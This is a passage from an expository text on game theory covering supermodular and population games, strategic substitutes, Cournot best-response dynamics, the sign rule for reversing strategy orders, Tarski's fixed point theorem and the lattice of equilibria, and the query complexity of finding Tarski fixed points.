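Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that when agents from two populations simply meet in pairs, the game is contractive only if the underlying two-player game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Contraction is a much less restrictive condition when payoffs also depend on an agent's own population, as in traffic.

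Checking whether real payoffs have the required signs takes data. *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (Wang, 2024) estimates how households' decisions to take up microfinance depended on their neighbours' choices in 43 Indian villages. The estimates showed strategic complementarity in only 16 villages, and Wang designed policies to raise take-up for those 16 alone. Although the estimates rely on a particular formula for payoffs, they are a reason to check for complementarity even where it seems likely, as in the spread of a new product.

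### Private types

People in the same role may differ in ways that others cannot see, such as how costly they find effort. If there are finitely many such types, each can be treated as its own population. Suppose agents care about the total share choosing each strategy, not who chooses it. A move from strategy j to j + 1 then has the same effect whichever type makes it, so all the blocks in a type's rows are identical. It is therefore enough to test one block per type, or a single block for the whole game if the types differ only in their costs.

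For example, suppose the cost per unit of effort in the minimum-effort game is 0.5 for half the players and 1.5 for the other half. The test matrix consists of four copies of 2I, so the game is supermodular. The advantage of another unit of effort is 2 × (the share of players above the current level) minus the player's own unit cost. Everyone choosing level 1 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing level 3. In a third equilibrium, the low-cost half chooses level 3 and the high-cost half chooses level 1. The share above each of the first two levels is then one half, so the benefit of another unit of effort is 1, which is more than the low cost of 0.5 but less than the high cost of 1.5.

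This approach has limits when types vary continuously. According to *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018), approximating a continuous range with finitely many types takes extra technical work, and each type still has a noticeable effect on the others.

In *Evolution in Bayesian Supermodular Population Games*, Lahkar (2013) defines supermodular games for large populations in which agents have private information, called their types. Lahkar proves that such a game has a highest and a lowest pure equilibrium, and that strategies in both are monotone in type. For example, if higher types have a lower cost of effort, they choose at least as much effort as lower types. Lahkar also shows that when agents respond to noisy payoffs, their behaviour converges to the set of equilibria of the noisy process.

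### A continuum of strategies

When strategies such as prices or hours of work can take any value in an interval, a population state is a probability distribution μ over the interval from 0 to 1. *A Deterministic Approximation Approach to the Continuum Logit Dynamic* (Lahkar, Mukherjee and Roy, 2022) extends the definition of a supermodular population game to this setting. The order on distributions is again stochastic dominance, and the game is supermodular if, for any strategies x < y, the payoff advantage of y over x is at least as large at a higher distribution. The definition compares all pairs because a strategy in an interval has no next-highest strategy to compare it with.

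Lahkar and colleagues believed their paper was the first on large-population supermodular games with a continuum of strategies. Dianetti and colleagues had already used the same order on distributions in 2019, but for mean-field games, in which players steer a random process over time. The published version of Lahkar and colleagues' paper, *The logit dynamic in supermodular games with a continuum of strategies* (Lahkar, Mukherjee and Roy, 2023), shows that a common form of noisy best response approaches equilibrium over long but finite periods.

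Two results in Mukherjee (2025), *On Perturbed Best Response Learning and Equilibrium Selection*, connect this definition to the earlier tests. Both assume that members of a population meet at random in pairs, with payoff f(x, y) from playing x against y. First, as with finitely many strategies, the population game is supermodular exactly when f has increasing differences, so for smooth f the cross-derivative test determines whether the game is supermodular.

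Second, a game with continuous payoffs is supermodular exactly when all its discrete versions are. Each version allows only the 2ⁿ evenly spaced strategies 0, 1/2ⁿ, 2/2ⁿ, …, 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The matrix test applies to each version.

Testing for complementarity on one grid of strategies is not enough, because a game can pass on a coarse grid and fail on a finer one. Suppose a player's payoff is f(x, y) = (x − 1.5x²)y, where x is the player's own strategy and y is the opponent's. With the strategies 0 and ½, the payoff gain per unit increase in y rises from 0 to 0.125 as x increases, so the game passes. With the strategies 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, the gain rises to about 0.156 at x = ¼ and then falls to 0.125 at x = ½, so the game fails. The cross-derivative is 1 − 3x, which is negative at every x above one third.

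## Substitutes, and when reversing an order turns them into complements

When payoffs have decreasing rather than increasing differences, a player's best response falls or stays the same as the others' strategies rise, except when strategies tie. Suppose that s is a best response to t, and that a higher strategy s′ is a best response to a higher t′. Moving from s to s′ gains at least 0 against t′ and at most 0 against t. Decreasing differences make the first gain no larger than the second, so both must be 0, which means s and s′ tie against both t and t′.

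### Quantity competition

The standard example of strategic substitutes is Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, in which firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make. With n firms, the price is A − Q, where Q is total output. Firm i has unit cost cᵢ and earns (A − Q − cᵢ)qᵢ. One more unit from any rival lowers firm i's marginal profit by 1, so every cross-derivative is −1. Firm i's best response is half of A − cᵢ − (the rivals' total output), or 0 if that is negative.

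Let A = 20 and let production cost nothing. In equilibrium each firm produces 20/(n + 1). The Jacobian of marginal profits has −2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues, −1 and −(n + 1), are all negative, so by Rosen's condition the equilibrium is unique for every n.

Whether firms reach it by best responding simultaneously depends on n. Let eᵢ be firm i's deviation from its equilibrium output. As long as all outputs stay positive, firm i's next deviation is −½ times the sum of the others' deviations. If the deviations add up to zero, the others' sum is −eᵢ, so each deviation halves every round. If all firms deviate by the same amount d, the next deviation is −(n − 1)d/2. The eigenvalues of the process are therefore ½ and −(n − 1)/2, and the second determines whether it converges. In the table, all firms start 0.8 above equilibrium.

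| Firms | Equilibrium output | −(n − 1)/2 | Output per firm in the first four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.67 | −0.5 | 7.47, 6.27, 6.87, 6.57 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | 5.8, 4.2, 5.8, 4.2 |
| 4 | 4 | −1.5 | 4.8, 2.8, 5.8, 1.3 |

Two firms converge, three oscillate forever and four move further away from equilibrium each round. Economists usually credit this result to a short paper by Theocharis from around 1960. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz, in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, point out that Palander had stated it in Swedish in 1939, with the more general condition that n − 1 times the slope of the best response must be smaller than 1 in absolute value for convergence.

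The swings stop growing because output can't fall below zero. The four firms in the table go on to 8.05, then 0, then 10, and then alternate between 0 and 10. Each firm chooses 10 because its rivals produced nothing in the last round, and together they produce 40, twice what buyers would take for free. Cánovas and colleagues prove that five or more firms with equal costs end up in this kind of cycle from every start, unless total output exactly equals its equilibrium level. Unequal costs can prevent the cycle. In one of their examples, the price is 1 − Q, three firms have unit costs of 0.8, and a fourth has a unit cost of 0.2. If all four start at zero, the low-cost firm ends up alone in the market, producing 0.4 every round, which is the equilibrium.

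Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* that with linear prices and any unit costs, simultaneous best responses always end at an equilibrium or in a two-period cycle.

### Slower adjustment

The instability arises because every firm responds fully at the same moment. Suppose instead that outputs change continuously, with each firm moving towards its current best response at its own speed kᵢ. According to *Price Increase and Stability with New Entries in Cournot Markets* (Villanova, Paradís and colleagues, 2012), McManus and Quandt showed in 1961 that the equilibrium is then stable for any number of firms and any speeds.

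The proof takes a few lines. Let E be the sum of the deviations. Firm i's best response differs from its current output by −½(E + eᵢ), so eᵢ changes at the rate −½kᵢ(E + eᵢ). Now take V = ½(E² + Σeᵢ²), which is zero only at the equilibrium. Its rate of change is

Σᵢ (E + eᵢ) × (rate of change of eᵢ) = −½ Σᵢ kᵢ(E + eᵢ)².

This is negative whenever some firm is not playing its best response, so V falls to zero. V also measures how far the game's potential is below its maximum. Each best response by a single firm raises the potential, so firms that revise one at a time also reach the equilibrium.

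Between the two extremes, firms might move a fraction λ of the way to their best response each round. If all n firms deviate from equilibrium by the same amount, each round multiplies that deviation by 1 − λ(n + 1)/2, so it shrinks to zero if λ < 4/(n + 1). Four firms converge if they move less than 80% of the way, and nine firms if they move less than 40%.

*Evolutionary Competition Between Adjustment Processes in Cournot Oligopoly* models firms that choose between adjustment rules. It finds that better-informed firms, which play the equilibrium output, raise the number of competitors the market can hold before it becomes unstable, though adding enough firms still tends to destabilise it.

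### Reversing one firm's order

Cournot competition between two firms becomes a supermodular game if we describe firm 2's choice as w = K − q₂, the output it holds back from its capacity K. When firm 2 holds back one more unit, firm 1's marginal profit rises by 1. When firm 1 makes one more unit, firm 2's marginal profit from holding back also rises by 1, so both cross-derivatives are +1. The market is the same, but a higher strategy now means more output for firm 1 and less for firm 2. Vives and Vravosinos note that the same reversal works in any two-player game of strategic substitutes, as long as each player's own variables are complements.

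With three firms, reversing orders cannot turn substitutes into complements for every pair. A pair of firms has a positive cross-derivative only if exactly one of the two has its order reversed. Among three firms, at least two must be treated alike, so the cross-derivative between those two stays negative. Yildiz therefore limits the method to the duopoly.

### The sign rule

The same reasoning gives a rule for any game in which each player chooses a number. Two players are linked if either one's strategy affects the other's marginal payoff, and the link has the sign of the cross-derivative. That sign must be the same at every profile, because reversing one player's order flips it everywhere, turning positive signs negative as well as negative signs positive.

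Let σᵢ be −1 if player i's order is reversed and +1 if it is not. Reversal multiplies the cross-derivative between i and j by σᵢσⱼ, so we need to choose σ's that make every link nonnegative. Each player on a cycle of links belongs to two of them, so each σᵢ appears twice in the product of the cycle's signs, and reversals never change that product. If a cycle has an odd number of negative links, its product is negative, and at least one negative link remains whichever orders are reversed.

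If every cycle has an even number of negative links, a suitable set of reversals exists. We can find one by keeping any one player's order and reversing the order of every other player reached from there through an odd number of negative links. Two routes to the same player can't give different results, because one would have an odd number of negative links and the other an even number, and together they would form a cycle with an odd number.

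A cycle may follow a link in either direction, and two players who influence each other already form one. In Matching Pennies, one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Their cycle has one negative link, so no reversal can make both links positive. In a triangle, reversals can make every link positive if two links are negative, but not if one or three are. For example, if player 1 has negative links with players 2 and 3, who complement each other, reversing the order of player 1's strategies is enough.

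When each player chooses several numbers, each variable can be reversed separately, and links between a player's own variables count too. In the earlier model where people choose both crime and education, the two activities are substitutes for each person, so the game fails the derivative test as written. But if friends reinforce each other within each activity and nothing links one person's crime to another's education, every cycle of links crosses between crime and education an even number of times. Replacing education with "education avoided" for everyone therefore makes the game supermodular.

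If all the links are negative, the rule requires every cycle to have even length. Such a network is called bipartite, meaning that its players split into two groups and all links run between the groups. *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (2026) proves that relabelling can turn substitutes into complements exactly when the network is bipartite. For any other network, the paper constructs a game of substitutes with no pure equilibrium, in which each player on an odd cycle wants to differ from the one before.

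Networks with links of both signs come up in models of friends and rivals. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (2025) calls a network structurally balanced if it obeys the sign rule. Such a network consists of two communities, with friendly links inside each and hostile links between them. After the relabelling, the game is a coordination game, and from any profile some sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium. Everyone takes the same action in the relabelled game exactly when the two communities take opposite actions in the original.

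### Mismatching Pennies on a ring

Suppose n players sit in a ring and each shows heads or tails. A player earns 1 for differing from the next player and 0 for matching. The links between players form one cycle, and all n links are negative.

With four players, reversing the strategy order for players 2 and 4 makes every player want to match the next one. The two pure equilibria, HTHT and THTH, become all low and all high.

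With three players no reversal works, and there is no pure equilibrium, because three players with two options can't all differ from the next. Starting from HHT, only player 1 matches the next player, so only player 1 wants to switch. That gives THT, where only player 3 wants to switch, and play continues:

HHT → THT → THH → TTH → HTH → HTT → HHT.

Only one player wants to move at each step of the cycle, so it doesn't matter whether players revise together or in turn. These three players therefore can't escape by taking turns, as four Cournot firms could. From HHH, however, simultaneous play alternates between HHH and TTT.

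Gradual adjustment can also fail to reach equilibrium. If each role has its own population and the populations follow the best response dynamic, a population's share on heads rises towards 1 when fewer than half of the next population show heads, and falls towards 0 when more than half do. The only equilibrium has every population split evenly, but the three shares can cycle forever, crossing one half in turn at equal intervals of length T.

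To find it, write r = e⁻ᵀ. After crossing one half, a population moves away for two intervals, reaching a distance of ½(1 − r²). It must return to one half in the third interval, which requires r(2 − r²) = 1. The solutions between 0 and 1 are r = 1, which is the equilibrium itself, and r ≈ 0.618. At r ≈ 0.618, each share swings between about 19% and 81%, and a full cycle takes about 2.9 units of time. If the populations start close to an even split but with different shares, their swings grow towards this size.

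### Hawk–Dove with one population and with two

Hawk–Dove has a second difference of −2, so with one population for each role the test matrix is [[0, −2], [−2, 0]]. Reversing the order of one population's strategies changes both off-diagonal entries to +2, so the game becomes supermodular.

With a single population, the test matrix is the number −2, and reversing the order leaves it unchanged. Renumbering the skills in the earlier model likewise left the crowding among workers unchanged. Under the sign rule, each of these populations has a negative link to itself, which is a cycle of length one.

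The two versions also behave differently. In the single population, as Sandholm shows, payoffs move the population towards the equilibrium of half hawks and half doves. With two populations, if 60% of the first and 40% of the second play hawk, hawk is the better choice for the first and dove for the second, so they move apart until one is all hawks and the other all doves. The even split is still an equilibrium, but a small difference between the populations is enough to move them away from it.

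### What happens if any order is allowed

Reversing orders gives the analyst limited freedom, because each player's strategies still have their own order and profiles are still compared player by player. In *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, Echenique (2001) studies what happens when the analyst may put any order on whole strategy profiles, provided that the profiles form a lattice and the joint best response is increasing in that order.

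In a game with two or more pure equilibria, the strategy profiles can always be ordered so that moving to a higher profile never lowers the best response. One such order places one equilibrium below every other profile, places another equilibrium above every other profile, and leaves the remaining profiles incomparable with each other. Any two distinct comparable profiles then include one of these two equilibria. The lowest profile is a best response to itself, and nothing is below it, so moving up from it cannot lower the best response. The same argument applies to moving up to the highest profile.

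The coordination game with payoffs diag(1, 2, 3) failed the matrix test under every order of its strategies, but it passes here because it has three pure equilibria with two players.

Suppose a game has exactly one pure equilibrium and each player always has a unique best response. Then some total order on strategy profiles (one that ranks every pair) makes the joint best response increasing exactly when repeated simultaneous best responses never return to any profile other than the equilibrium. Cournot competition with two firms meets this condition. With three firms, it has a unique equilibrium but also two-period cycles, so no total order works. In Echenique's example of failure, each player has three strategies. Both players earn 2 if they both choose the first, and the other two strategies form a game of Matching Pennies, which creates the cycle.

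The result comes with qualifications:

- If players can have several best responses, but finitely many, the absence of cycles still guarantees an order. The converse needs a stronger sense of "increasing", and the equilibrium must be the only best response to itself.
- With infinitely many profiles, a lattice can lack the limits of its rising sequences, and an increasing best response on it can then have cycles. Finite games do not have this problem.
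- In infinite games, the absence of cycles does not mean that play settles. Rotating a disc by an irrational fraction of a turn fixes only the centre and never returns any other point to its starting place, yet no other point gets closer to the centre.

One application is that two-by-two games, apart from rare cases with ties, either have no pure equilibrium, like Matching Pennies, or have complementarities under some order. A later version by Echenique adds that there is also such an order for generic finite two-player games with an ordinal potential, a function that rises whenever a player switches to a better strategy.

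This freedom to choose the order removes most of the concept's content. By the theorems about complementarities, reasonable play lies between the lowest and highest equilibria. Under the constructed order, these are the lowest and highest profiles in the whole game, so the theorems exclude nothing. In the game of technical standards, they exclude nothing under any other order either. The mismatched profiles (1, 2) and (2, 1) are each other's joint best response. If one were lower than the other, an increasing best response would also have to make it higher, so they must be incomparable. Since the game has only four profiles, the two equilibria must then be the lowest and highest elements of any lattice.

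Predictions about how an equilibrium changes are harder to obtain by choosing an order. Suppose a new policy moves the equilibrium from e to e′, and at some other profile it switches the joint best response from e′ to e. Any order in which the policy raises best responses everywhere must rank e above e′, so it cannot also rank the new equilibrium above the old one.

Vives and Vravosinos conclude that most games have complementarities if the analyst may build the order after finding the equilibria, though they add that this is of little practical use. Reversing the order on a firm's output, by contrast, requires only the signs of the payoff cross-derivatives, so the analyst can check the resulting increasing differences before solving the game.

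### What holds for substitutes as they are

When no reversal works, other features of a game can still guarantee an equilibrium. One is aggregation, where each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and the sum of everyone's. Vives and Vravosinos report that such a game has a pure equilibrium if best responses are continuous and fall as the others' total rises, and that the equilibrium is unique if the slopes of the best responses are also greater than −1. In linear Cournot competition the slope is never below −½, so the equilibrium is unique for any number of firms. The result doesn't cover the three-player ring, because each player there responds to only one of the other two.

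*"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* cites Kukushkin's 2004 proof that in finite games with additive aggregation, players who switch one at a time to best responses that raise their payoffs always reach an equilibrium, whether strategies are complements or substitutes.

Whether agents settle can also depend on whether they count themselves when they revise. Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022), in *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations*, describe three agents who take turns switching to whichever of two colours fewer of the three are using. They never settle, because in any two-to-one split, an agent with the majority colour will switch and make the other colour the majority. If each agent counted only the other two, any two-to-one split would be an equilibrium, since the two agents who share a colour would each see one agent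 of each colour and have no reason to switch.

If one round of simultaneous best responses reverses the order of two profiles, a second round restores it, so the best response applied twice is increasing. Suppose all players start at their lowest strategies. Their profile two rounds later can't be lower, and by the same argument the profiles in even rounds never fall and those in odd rounds never rise. If strategies lie in closed intervals and best responses are continuous, the two sequences converge to limits that are best responses to each other. If the limits coincide, they are an equilibrium. Otherwise, play approaches a cycle that alternates between them. Other starting points can lead to longer cycles, such as the six-step cycle on the ring, so the result of Liu and colleagues depends on the special form of linear Cournot competition.

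Two-period cycles also determine whether players can reach equilibrium by reasoning alone. A game is dominance-solvable if repeatedly deleting strategies that are worse than some alternative, whatever the others do, leaves a single profile. Under strategic complements, any game with only one equilibrium is dominance-solvable. *A fixed point characterization of the dominance-solvability of lattice games* (2007) proves that a game with strategic substitutes is dominance-solvable only if the best response applied twice has a single fixed point, which rules out two-period cycles as well as second equilibria.

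In the Cournot example with A = 20, no firm should make more than the monopoly output of 10. With two firms, it follows that neither should make less than 5, then that neither should make more than 7.5, and so on, with the bounds converging to 6.67. With three firms, a firm's two rivals together might still make anything from 0 to 20, so every output from 0 to 10 remains a best response to some rival total. The argument rules out no further outputs after the first step, even though the equilibrium is unique.

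## The least and greatest equilibria

In a supermodular game, each player's best response rises with the other players' strategies. There is therefore a lowest and a highest equilibrium, both pure, and every strategy that survives the deletion of dominated strategies lies between them. If the equilibrium is unique, only the equilibrium strategies survive. In the Cournot game with three firms, by contrast, the equilibrium is unique, yet every output from 0 to 10 survives.

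### Why best responses rise

A player may have several best responses to the same choices by the others. By Topkis's monotonicity theorem, neither the smallest nor the largest of these falls when the others raise their choices from t to t′.

Suppose strategies are single numbers. Let s be the largest best response to t, and let r be any lower strategy. Moving from r up to s does not lower the payoff against t, because s is a best response. By increasing differences, the move does not lower the payoff against any higher t′ either. So r cannot be the largest best response to t′, because s is higher and does at least as well. The largest best response to t′ is therefore at least s.

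Let s be the smallest best response to t. Any strategy r lower than s is not a best response to t, so moving from r to s raises the payoff against t, and hence also against t′. Therefore r is not a best response to t′ either.

If a strategy has several parts, two best responses may not be comparable, so the proof uses their join s ∨ s′ and meet s ∧ s′. Let t ≤ t′, and let s be a best response to t and s′ a best response to t′. Moving from s ∧ s′ to s gains at least 0 against t. By supermodularity, moving from s′ to s ∨ s′ gains at least as much against t, and by increasing differences it gains at least 0 against t′. So s ∨ s′ is also a best response to t′. If s′ is the largest best response to t′, it is therefore at least s. Setting t = t′ shows that the join of two best responses is a best response, so in a finite game there is always a largest best response to t. A symmetric argument covers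 meets and smallest best responses.

The two-strategy argument also works for populations, with states x and y in place of t and t′. If y dominates x, the payoff advantage of any higher strategy over any lower one is at least as large at y as at x. The lowest and highest optimal strategies in each population are therefore at least as high at y as at x.

### Climbing from the bottom, descending from the top

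Suppose every player in a finite supermodular game starts at their lowest strategy, and in each round switches to their smallest best response to the previous profile. The second profile is at least as high as the first, because the first is the lowest possible. A player's smallest best response never falls when the others' strategies rise, so each later profile is also at least as high as the one before. The game has finitely many profiles, so the sequence eventually stops changing, and the profile it reaches is a Nash equilibrium.

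A climb from the lowest profile by smallest best responses ends at the lowest equilibrium. Let e be any equilibrium. The starting profile is at or below e. If some profile in the climb is at or below e, the next one is no higher than the smallest best response to e, which is no higher than e itself. So every profile in the climb is at or below e, and so is the equilibrium where it ends. In the same way, a descent from the highest profile by largest best responses ends at the highest equilibrium.

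Suppose eight people can join a tool-sharing club. A member's payoff is the total number of members minus a personal cost, and a non-member gets 0.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

If the club starts empty, person 1 joins in the first round, person 2 in the second and person 3 in the third. Membership stops at three because being the fourth member is not worth person 4's cost of 4.5. If the club starts full, person 8 leaves first because belonging to a club of eight is not worth their cost of 9.5. Person 7 leaves next because belonging to a club of seven is not worth their cost of 7.5. The other six stay. The lowest equilibrium has three members and the highest has six, and no other pure equilibrium lies between them.

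With infinitely many strategies, repeated best responses from the lowest or highest strategies may never stop changing, but they converge, and the limit is an equilibrium because payoffs are continuous. In the earlier search game, the best response to an effort of x is √x. Efforts that start at 2 fall to 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09, approaching 1, while efforts that start at 0 stay there. All equilibria therefore lie between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

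In a population game, the climb and the descent pass only through states in which each population is unanimous, so the lowest and highest equilibria are unanimous too. In the minimum-effort game, everyone chooses level 1 in the lowest equilibrium and level 3 in the highest. Hawk-Dove with one population has no unanimous equilibrium, which also shows that it is not supermodular under either order of its strategies.

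### Tarski's theorem

Alfred Tarski's 1955 fixed point theorem gives the same conclusion without iteration. It states that an increasing function f from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, a point x with f(x) = x, and that the fixed points of f form a complete lattice.

To find the greatest fixed point of the increasing map f, let b be the join of all points x with x ≤ f(x). Each such x is below b, so x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b). Thus f(b) is an upper bound for these points, and b ≤ f(b) because b is their least upper bound. Applying f to both sides gives f(b) ≤ f(f(b)), so f(b) is also one of these points. Hence f(b) ≤ b, and so f(b) = b. Every fixed point satisfies x ≤ f(x) and is therefore at most b, so b is the greatest fixed point.

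Applying the theorem to the largest best response gives the highest equilibrium, and applying it to the smallest gives the lowest. If best responses are unique, the theorem also describes all the equilibria in between. If there are ties, the fixed points of the largest or smallest best response can leave out some equilibria. For example, in a game where every payoff is 0, every profile is an equilibrium, but only the lowest profile is a fixed point of the smallest best response.

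In 1994, Lin Zhou extended Tarski's theorem to maps that assign a set to each point, which allows for tied best responses. The sets must rise in the way that Topkis's theorem guarantees for best responses, and each must contain the joins and meets of all its nonempty subsets. It follows that the pure equilibria of a supermodular game form a complete lattice, which means that any group of equilibria has a lowest equilibrium at or above all of them and a highest one at or below all of them.

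### When the join is not an equilibrium

The lowest equilibrium above two others can be higher than their join. Suppose five friends are deciding whether to go to a quiz. Ana and Ben each want to go exactly when the other goes, and so do Cal and Dee. Eve wants to go if at least three others do. There are four equilibria: nobody goes, only Ana and Ben go, only Cal and Dee go, or everyone goes. In the join of the second and third, everyone except Eve goes. This is not an equilibrium, because Eve wants to go too. The lowest equilibrium above both is the one where everyone goes.

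The join of two equilibria can fail to be an equilibrium only because someone who stays home would rather go. Each person who goes in the join also goes in at least one of the two equilibria, and at least as many others go in the join, so nobody who goes wants to drop out.

Neary uses this to construct the joins and meets of the equilibrium lattice. Starting from the ordinary join of two equilibria, players switch upwards one at a time until nobody gains by doing so. The order does not matter, because one player's upward switch never makes another's less attractive. At the end, nobody gains by switching down either, because the upward switches only make high actions more attractive. The process cannot pass any equilibrium above both of the original two, so it ends at the lowest such equilibrium. Starting from the ordinary meet and allowing only downward switches gives the highest equilibrium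 below both.

Neary illustrates the downward process on a network of six players who choose a or b, where b is the higher action. The links are 1–6, 2–3, 2–4, 2–6 and 4–5. Each player prefers b if more than 60% of their neighbours choose it. In one equilibrium, players 2, 3, 4 and 5 choose b, and in another, players 1, 2, 3 and 6 do. In the meet, only players 2 and 3 choose b. Only one of player 2's three neighbours then chooses b, so player 2 switches to a, and player 3 follows. Everyone therefore chooses a in the highest equilibrium below both.

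Neary proves the result for games with two actions and unique best responses, and reports that it extends to any number of actions if each player's actions have a complete ranking and best responses stay unique.

### Repairs and extensions from 2024

Zhou's proof for games wrongly assumed that the sublattices containing all their own joins and meets are exactly those that are closed in the interval topology. *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games* gives a counterexample on the same kind of lattice as Yu's counterexample to Shannon and Milgrom, with infinitely many incomparable points between a lowest and a highest one. Removing one middle point leaves a set that contains all its joins and meets but is not closed. The paper repairs the proof by using compactness instead.

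It also allows one player's choice to restrict another's. Suppose a treaty forbids either of two countries to exceed the other's arms stock by more than one unit. The permitted pairs of stocks form a lattice under the usual joins and meets, so the equilibria, meaning the pairs from which neither country gains by a permitted change in its own stock, still form a complete lattice. A shared budget does not qualify because the choices it allows, like the earlier budget set, do not form a lattice.

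Yu's *Generalization of Zhou Fixed Point Theorem* (2024) relaxes Zhou's requirement on the sets. Each set must still have its own joins and meets, but these need not be the same as those in the larger lattice. The full lattice of equilibria therefore exists under the mild, order-based continuity that Milgrom and Roberts used to prove only that a highest and a lowest equilibrium exist.

### What reasoning alone can rule out

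Milgrom and Roberts prove that in a supermodular game, every strategy profile that survives the repeated deletion of dominated strategies lies between the least and greatest equilibria.

Each round of deletion matches a step of the climb and the descent. Suppose the others will not go above some profile t̄, and let b be a player's largest best response to t̄. Moving from b to any higher strategy r lowers the player's payoff against t̄, because r is not a best response. By increasing differences, it also lowers the payoff against everything below t̄. So b dominates r, and the player can delete every strategy above b. A similar argument deletes everything below the smallest best response to the lowest profile still possible. (With several variables per strategy, the dominating strategy is the meet of b and r.) The least and greatest equilibria survive every round, because each strategy in them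 is a best response to strategies that also survive.

In the tool-sharing club, person 1 joins whatever the others do, and person 8 never joins. Given this, person 2 joins and person 7 does not, and then person 3 joins. No more strategies can be deleted as dominated. Persons 4, 5 and 6 would each join if the other two did, but they can't work out from dominance whether the other two will.

The same bounds apply to most other accounts of rational play:

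- rationalizable strategies, meaning those a player could justify by beliefs about opponents who are themselves playing justifiable strategies
- mixed equilibria
- correlated equilibria, in which players act on private signals from a shared random device

If a supermodular game has only one pure equilibrium, the two bounds coincide. The game is then dominance-solvable and has no other equilibrium, mixed or correlated. The earlier price game is an example. In other games, such as the game of technical standards, the bounds exclude no strategies.

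### How the extreme equilibria respond to change

Suppose payoffs also depend on a parameter τ, such as a subsidy or the state of demand, and a higher τ never reduces any player's gain from moving to a higher strategy. Then raising τ never lowers the least or greatest equilibrium. A higher τ never lowers the smallest or largest best response to any profile, so each step of the climb from the bottom and of the descent from the top ends at least as high as before. For smooth payoffs, the condition is that the cross-derivative of each player's payoff in τ and each of that player's own variables is never negative.

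Paying each member of the club a subsidy of 1 lowers every cost by 1. At the three-member equilibrium, this directly leads persons 4 and 5 to join, since each would be the fourth member at a cost of 3.5. Their joining leads person 6 to join, and then person 7. The lowest equilibrium rises from three members to seven and the highest from six to seven, so the equilibrium becomes unique.

Equilibria between the least and the greatest can move the other way. In the earlier network game with two players, each player's best response is 1.25 times the other's effort minus 1, limited to the range from 0 to 10. In equilibrium, both choose the same effort, which is 0, 4 or 10. If the constant rises from −1 to −0.5, effort becomes more attractive, yet the middle equilibrium falls from 4 to 2, while the other two stay at 0 and 10.

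Milgrom and Roberts show that if each player's payoff rises with the others' strategies, everyone does at least as well in a higher equilibrium as in a lower one. To see why, let y and z be equilibria with y above z. A player at y earns at least what they would earn by switching to their strategy in z while the others stay at y. That is at least what they earn at z, where the others' strategies are lower. We only need to check the condition at each player's lowest strategy, because increasing differences extends it to the player's other strategies. Members and non-members of the club all do at least as well with six members as with three.

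If payoffs fall with the others' strategies, as in an arms race, everyone prefers the lowest equilibrium. If some players gain from higher choices by the others and some lose, their interests conflict. In a Cournot duopoly with several equilibria, each firm prefers the equilibrium where its own output is highest and its rival's is lowest.

Even the best equilibrium can give every player a lower payoff than another outcome would. In the price game, each firm earns 32 in equilibrium, but if both charged 6 instead of 4, each would earn 36.

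### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Best-response iteration from the lowest strategy profile can take many rounds. Every round before the last raises at least one variable, so a game with d variables of N levels each may take up to d(N − 1) + 1 rounds. For two firms with a million possible prices each, that is about two million rounds.

Repeated halving is much faster in this case. Each check computes firm 2's best response to firm 1's middle price m, and then firm 1's best response to that. If the result is above m, there is an equilibrium in which firm 1 charges more than m. This is because the same two steps, started from any price above m, also lead to a price above m, so Tarski's theorem applies to the upper half on its own. Each check halves the range, so about 20 are enough for a million prices.

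Halving finds some equilibrium, but not necessarily the lowest one. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* shows that finding the lowest is NP-hard, even for two players who each choose one number, when a short program computes the best responses. In the proof, each number x stands for one way of assigning true or false to the variables of a logical formula. Let f(x) = x if the assignment satisfies the formula and f(x) = x + 1 if it does not, with one extra number at the top that f leaves fixed. This function is increasing, and its lowest fixed point is below the top exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Player 1 chooses x and wants to match player 2's number y, and player 2 wants to match f(x), so the equilibria are the fixed points of f.

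The same construction turns any Tarski problem with d variables into a supermodular game between two players with d variables each. Conversely, finding an equilibrium of a supermodular game is a Tarski problem for the largest best response, so the two tasks are essentially equally hard. Researchers measure the difficulty by the number of queries, where one query reveals the function's value at one point. Nested binary search over the variables takes about (log N)ᵈ queries, and for years it was unclear how many of those queries were necessary.

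Chen, Gao and colleagues largely settled the question in October 2026 with *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*. Their algorithm needs at most about 5ᵈ(log N)ᵏ queries, where k is the base-2 logarithm of d, rounded up. For 16 variables, the exponent of log N is 4, down from 6 in the best earlier result. They also prove that the exponent must grow in proportion to the logarithm of d.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds*, explain why the exponent must grow. They hide a number that an algorithm can find only by comparisons, and the result of each comparison appears only at the fixed point of a smaller Tarski problem. The algorithm must solve a smaller problem for each of about log N comparisons, so the numbers of queries multiply. Each use of the construction turns a problem with d variables into one with 4d + 1 and adds one to the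 exponent.

The exponent of log n is 2 for two to four variables. *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem Is Ω(log³ n)-Hard* (Zólomy, 2026) proves that deterministic algorithms require an exponent of 3 for six variables. Combined with the upper bound of Chen and colleagues, this fixes the exponent at 3 for six to ten variables. For five variables, it is either 2 or 3.

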